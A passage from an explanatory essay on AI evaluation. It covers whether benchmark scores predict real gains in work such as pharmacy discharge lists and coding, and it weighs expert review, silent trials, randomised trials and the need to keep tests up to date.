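But these correlations arise partly because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Zhu found that the main factor behind the scores closely tracks release date. A hospital choosing between two models from the same month can't rely on that trend. Some pairs of tests are also barely correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge, although most of the pairs it examined were more closely related.

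*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) offers a middle way, which is to reweight an existing benchmark's questions so that its ranking of models better matches one based on people's preferences. The new weights, calculated from small and medium-sized models, also worked for much larger ones. A hospital could have pharmacists rank several systems' discharge lists and use the result to reweight a cheap quiz for later models. It would have to repeat the comparison from time to time, because the quiz still leaves out questioning patients.

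### Whether better scores mean better results

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether any of the systems is good enough to use. Suppose four systems score 95, 90, 85 and 80 per cent on the drug-interaction quiz, while 24, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of their discharge lists are usable. Both tests rank the systems in the same order. But in the earlier example of checking time, a tool saved time only if more than 25 per cent of its lists were usable, so all four would slow the pharmacist down.

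*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 exam questions into conversations between people and chatbots. Working alone, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than a much smaller model. When people used the models to answer the questions, the gap shrank to 9 points, or 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. Testing the models alone identified the better one but greatly overstated how much its users would benefit.

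Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, reports a randomised experiment in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, either without AI or with one of 13 models. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 per cent. On analytical tasks, the models' own work improved with the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged more than 6 out of 7. People using AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, so those with the strongest models apparently made the models' output worse. The tasks took 20 to 60 minutes in a basic chat window, and people may use a good draft better in their own jobs. Still, someone who tested only the models would have predicted an improvement in quality that didn't happen.

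A study of everyday programming addresses the question more directly. In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 others who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of code changes merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval −1.4 to +4.3), and five ordinary model upgrades didn't raise it either.

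The study had little room to find an improvement, because the Fable 5 users were already getting about 93 per cent of their changes merged before the model came out. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95 per cent of those merged were merged by the person who proposed them, so a merge rarely meant that a colleague had approved the code. The study didn't measure how long developers spent on each change. Hua suggests that developers mostly give AI tasks that older models can already do. If so, a higher benchmark score may matter a great deal for hard problems but very little for routine ones. The result is good evidence against assuming that an 11-point lead will produce more finished work, but weak evidence that the better model had no advantage.

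### How much realism to buy

A buyer can use cheap tests to draw up a shortlist and then decide how much more evidence to pay for. That decision depends on how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and how much the intended use differs from anything already tested.

| Situation | Example | Evidence to get before relying on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, and an existing test is close to the work | Summaries that a reporter uses as private notes | Practitioners review the existing test's tasks |
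| Mistakes are serious or hard to undo, or no existing test is close | Comparing suppliers' contracts with a company's standard terms | A test built with practitioners, then a silent trial |
| Mistakes are serious and hard to undo, and the benefit depends on what people do with the output | Drafting discharge lists | A test built with practitioners, a silent trial, then a randomised trial |

Expert review is the least expensive option. Two pharmacists could spend an afternoon reading a benchmark's tasks and noting what is missing. They might reject the drug-interaction quiz within minutes, saving the hospital the cost of running it.

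In a silent trial, the system works on real cases as they arrive, but the staff handling them don't see its output. Pharmacists later compare its lists with the records and with what their colleagues did. If they found no critical errors in 300 discharges, the true rate would probably be below 1 per cent. At 15 minutes per list, reviewing all 300 would take 75 hours. The hospital should decide beforehand what reviewers must do if the system flags a danger that staff missed.

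A silent trial replaces tidy test files with real ones, so it is good for testing task assumptions. It can't test outcome assumptions, because nobody acts on the output. The system also can't question the patient or call the doctor, because the trial would no longer be silent, so the hospital still needs the simulated conversations to test those skills.

A randomised trial shows what changes when staff use the system. Suppose 20 per cent of patients currently go home with a mistake in their medication list. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 15 per cent, the hospital would need about 900 patients in each group. It would need more if it assigned the tool to whole wards instead of individual patients, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar results. One hospital may not be able to afford this, but several could share a trial, or the developer could pay for it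 and let independent researchers run it.

The buyer can stop once a fair test rules the system out. If half of its lists contain critical errors in the practitioner-built test, a ward trial would waste money. When the test is for dangerous capabilities, a low score on a cheap version is less conclusive, because a determined attacker may have better tools and more time than the testers. A high score can justify precautions while slower studies continue. Developers should demand more evidence before letting anyone download a model, since they can't take it back.

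### Keeping the test up to date

A test can also become outdated as AI changes the work. Woods and Dekker called this the envisioned world problem. In *Position*, Lee (2026) expects some firms to redesign jobs around new bottlenecks and warns that the relationship between benchmark scores and performance at work can change quickly.

Scientific research may already be changing in this way. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas a new bottleneck and the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders. This is plausible because a system can suggest hypotheses much faster than a laboratory can test them. But the article draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, so it is better evidence of what developers expect than of how scientists elsewhere spend their time.

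If checking hypotheses becomes the slow part of research, a benchmark that rewards producing more of them will measure something scientists already have too much of. Testing whether a system can choose which of 50 hypotheses deserves a month in the laboratory would be more useful. Existing tests may also miss how the stages of research fit together. *From Task Executors to Research Partners* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 benchmarks for early-stage biomedical research and found that all of them tested parts of the work separately. None checked, for example, whether a system planning an experiment accounted for a change the scientist had made to the hypothesis two days earlier.

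The discharge test could become outdated in the same way. If the system drafts a list in four minutes, waiting for the doctor's decision will take up more of the afternoon, and a short, clear proposal to the doctor will matter more than a fast draft. The designer should review the tasks with working pharmacists at least once a year, and whenever the hospital changes its record system, its rules or the AI product.

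Changing the tasks makes scores harder to compare over time, so the designer should keep some of the old tasks and run at least one earlier system on the new version. Suppose that system scored 80 per cent on the old test and scores 65 per cent on the new one. A newer system that scores 75 per cent on the new test is doing better than the earlier system, even though its score is below 80.
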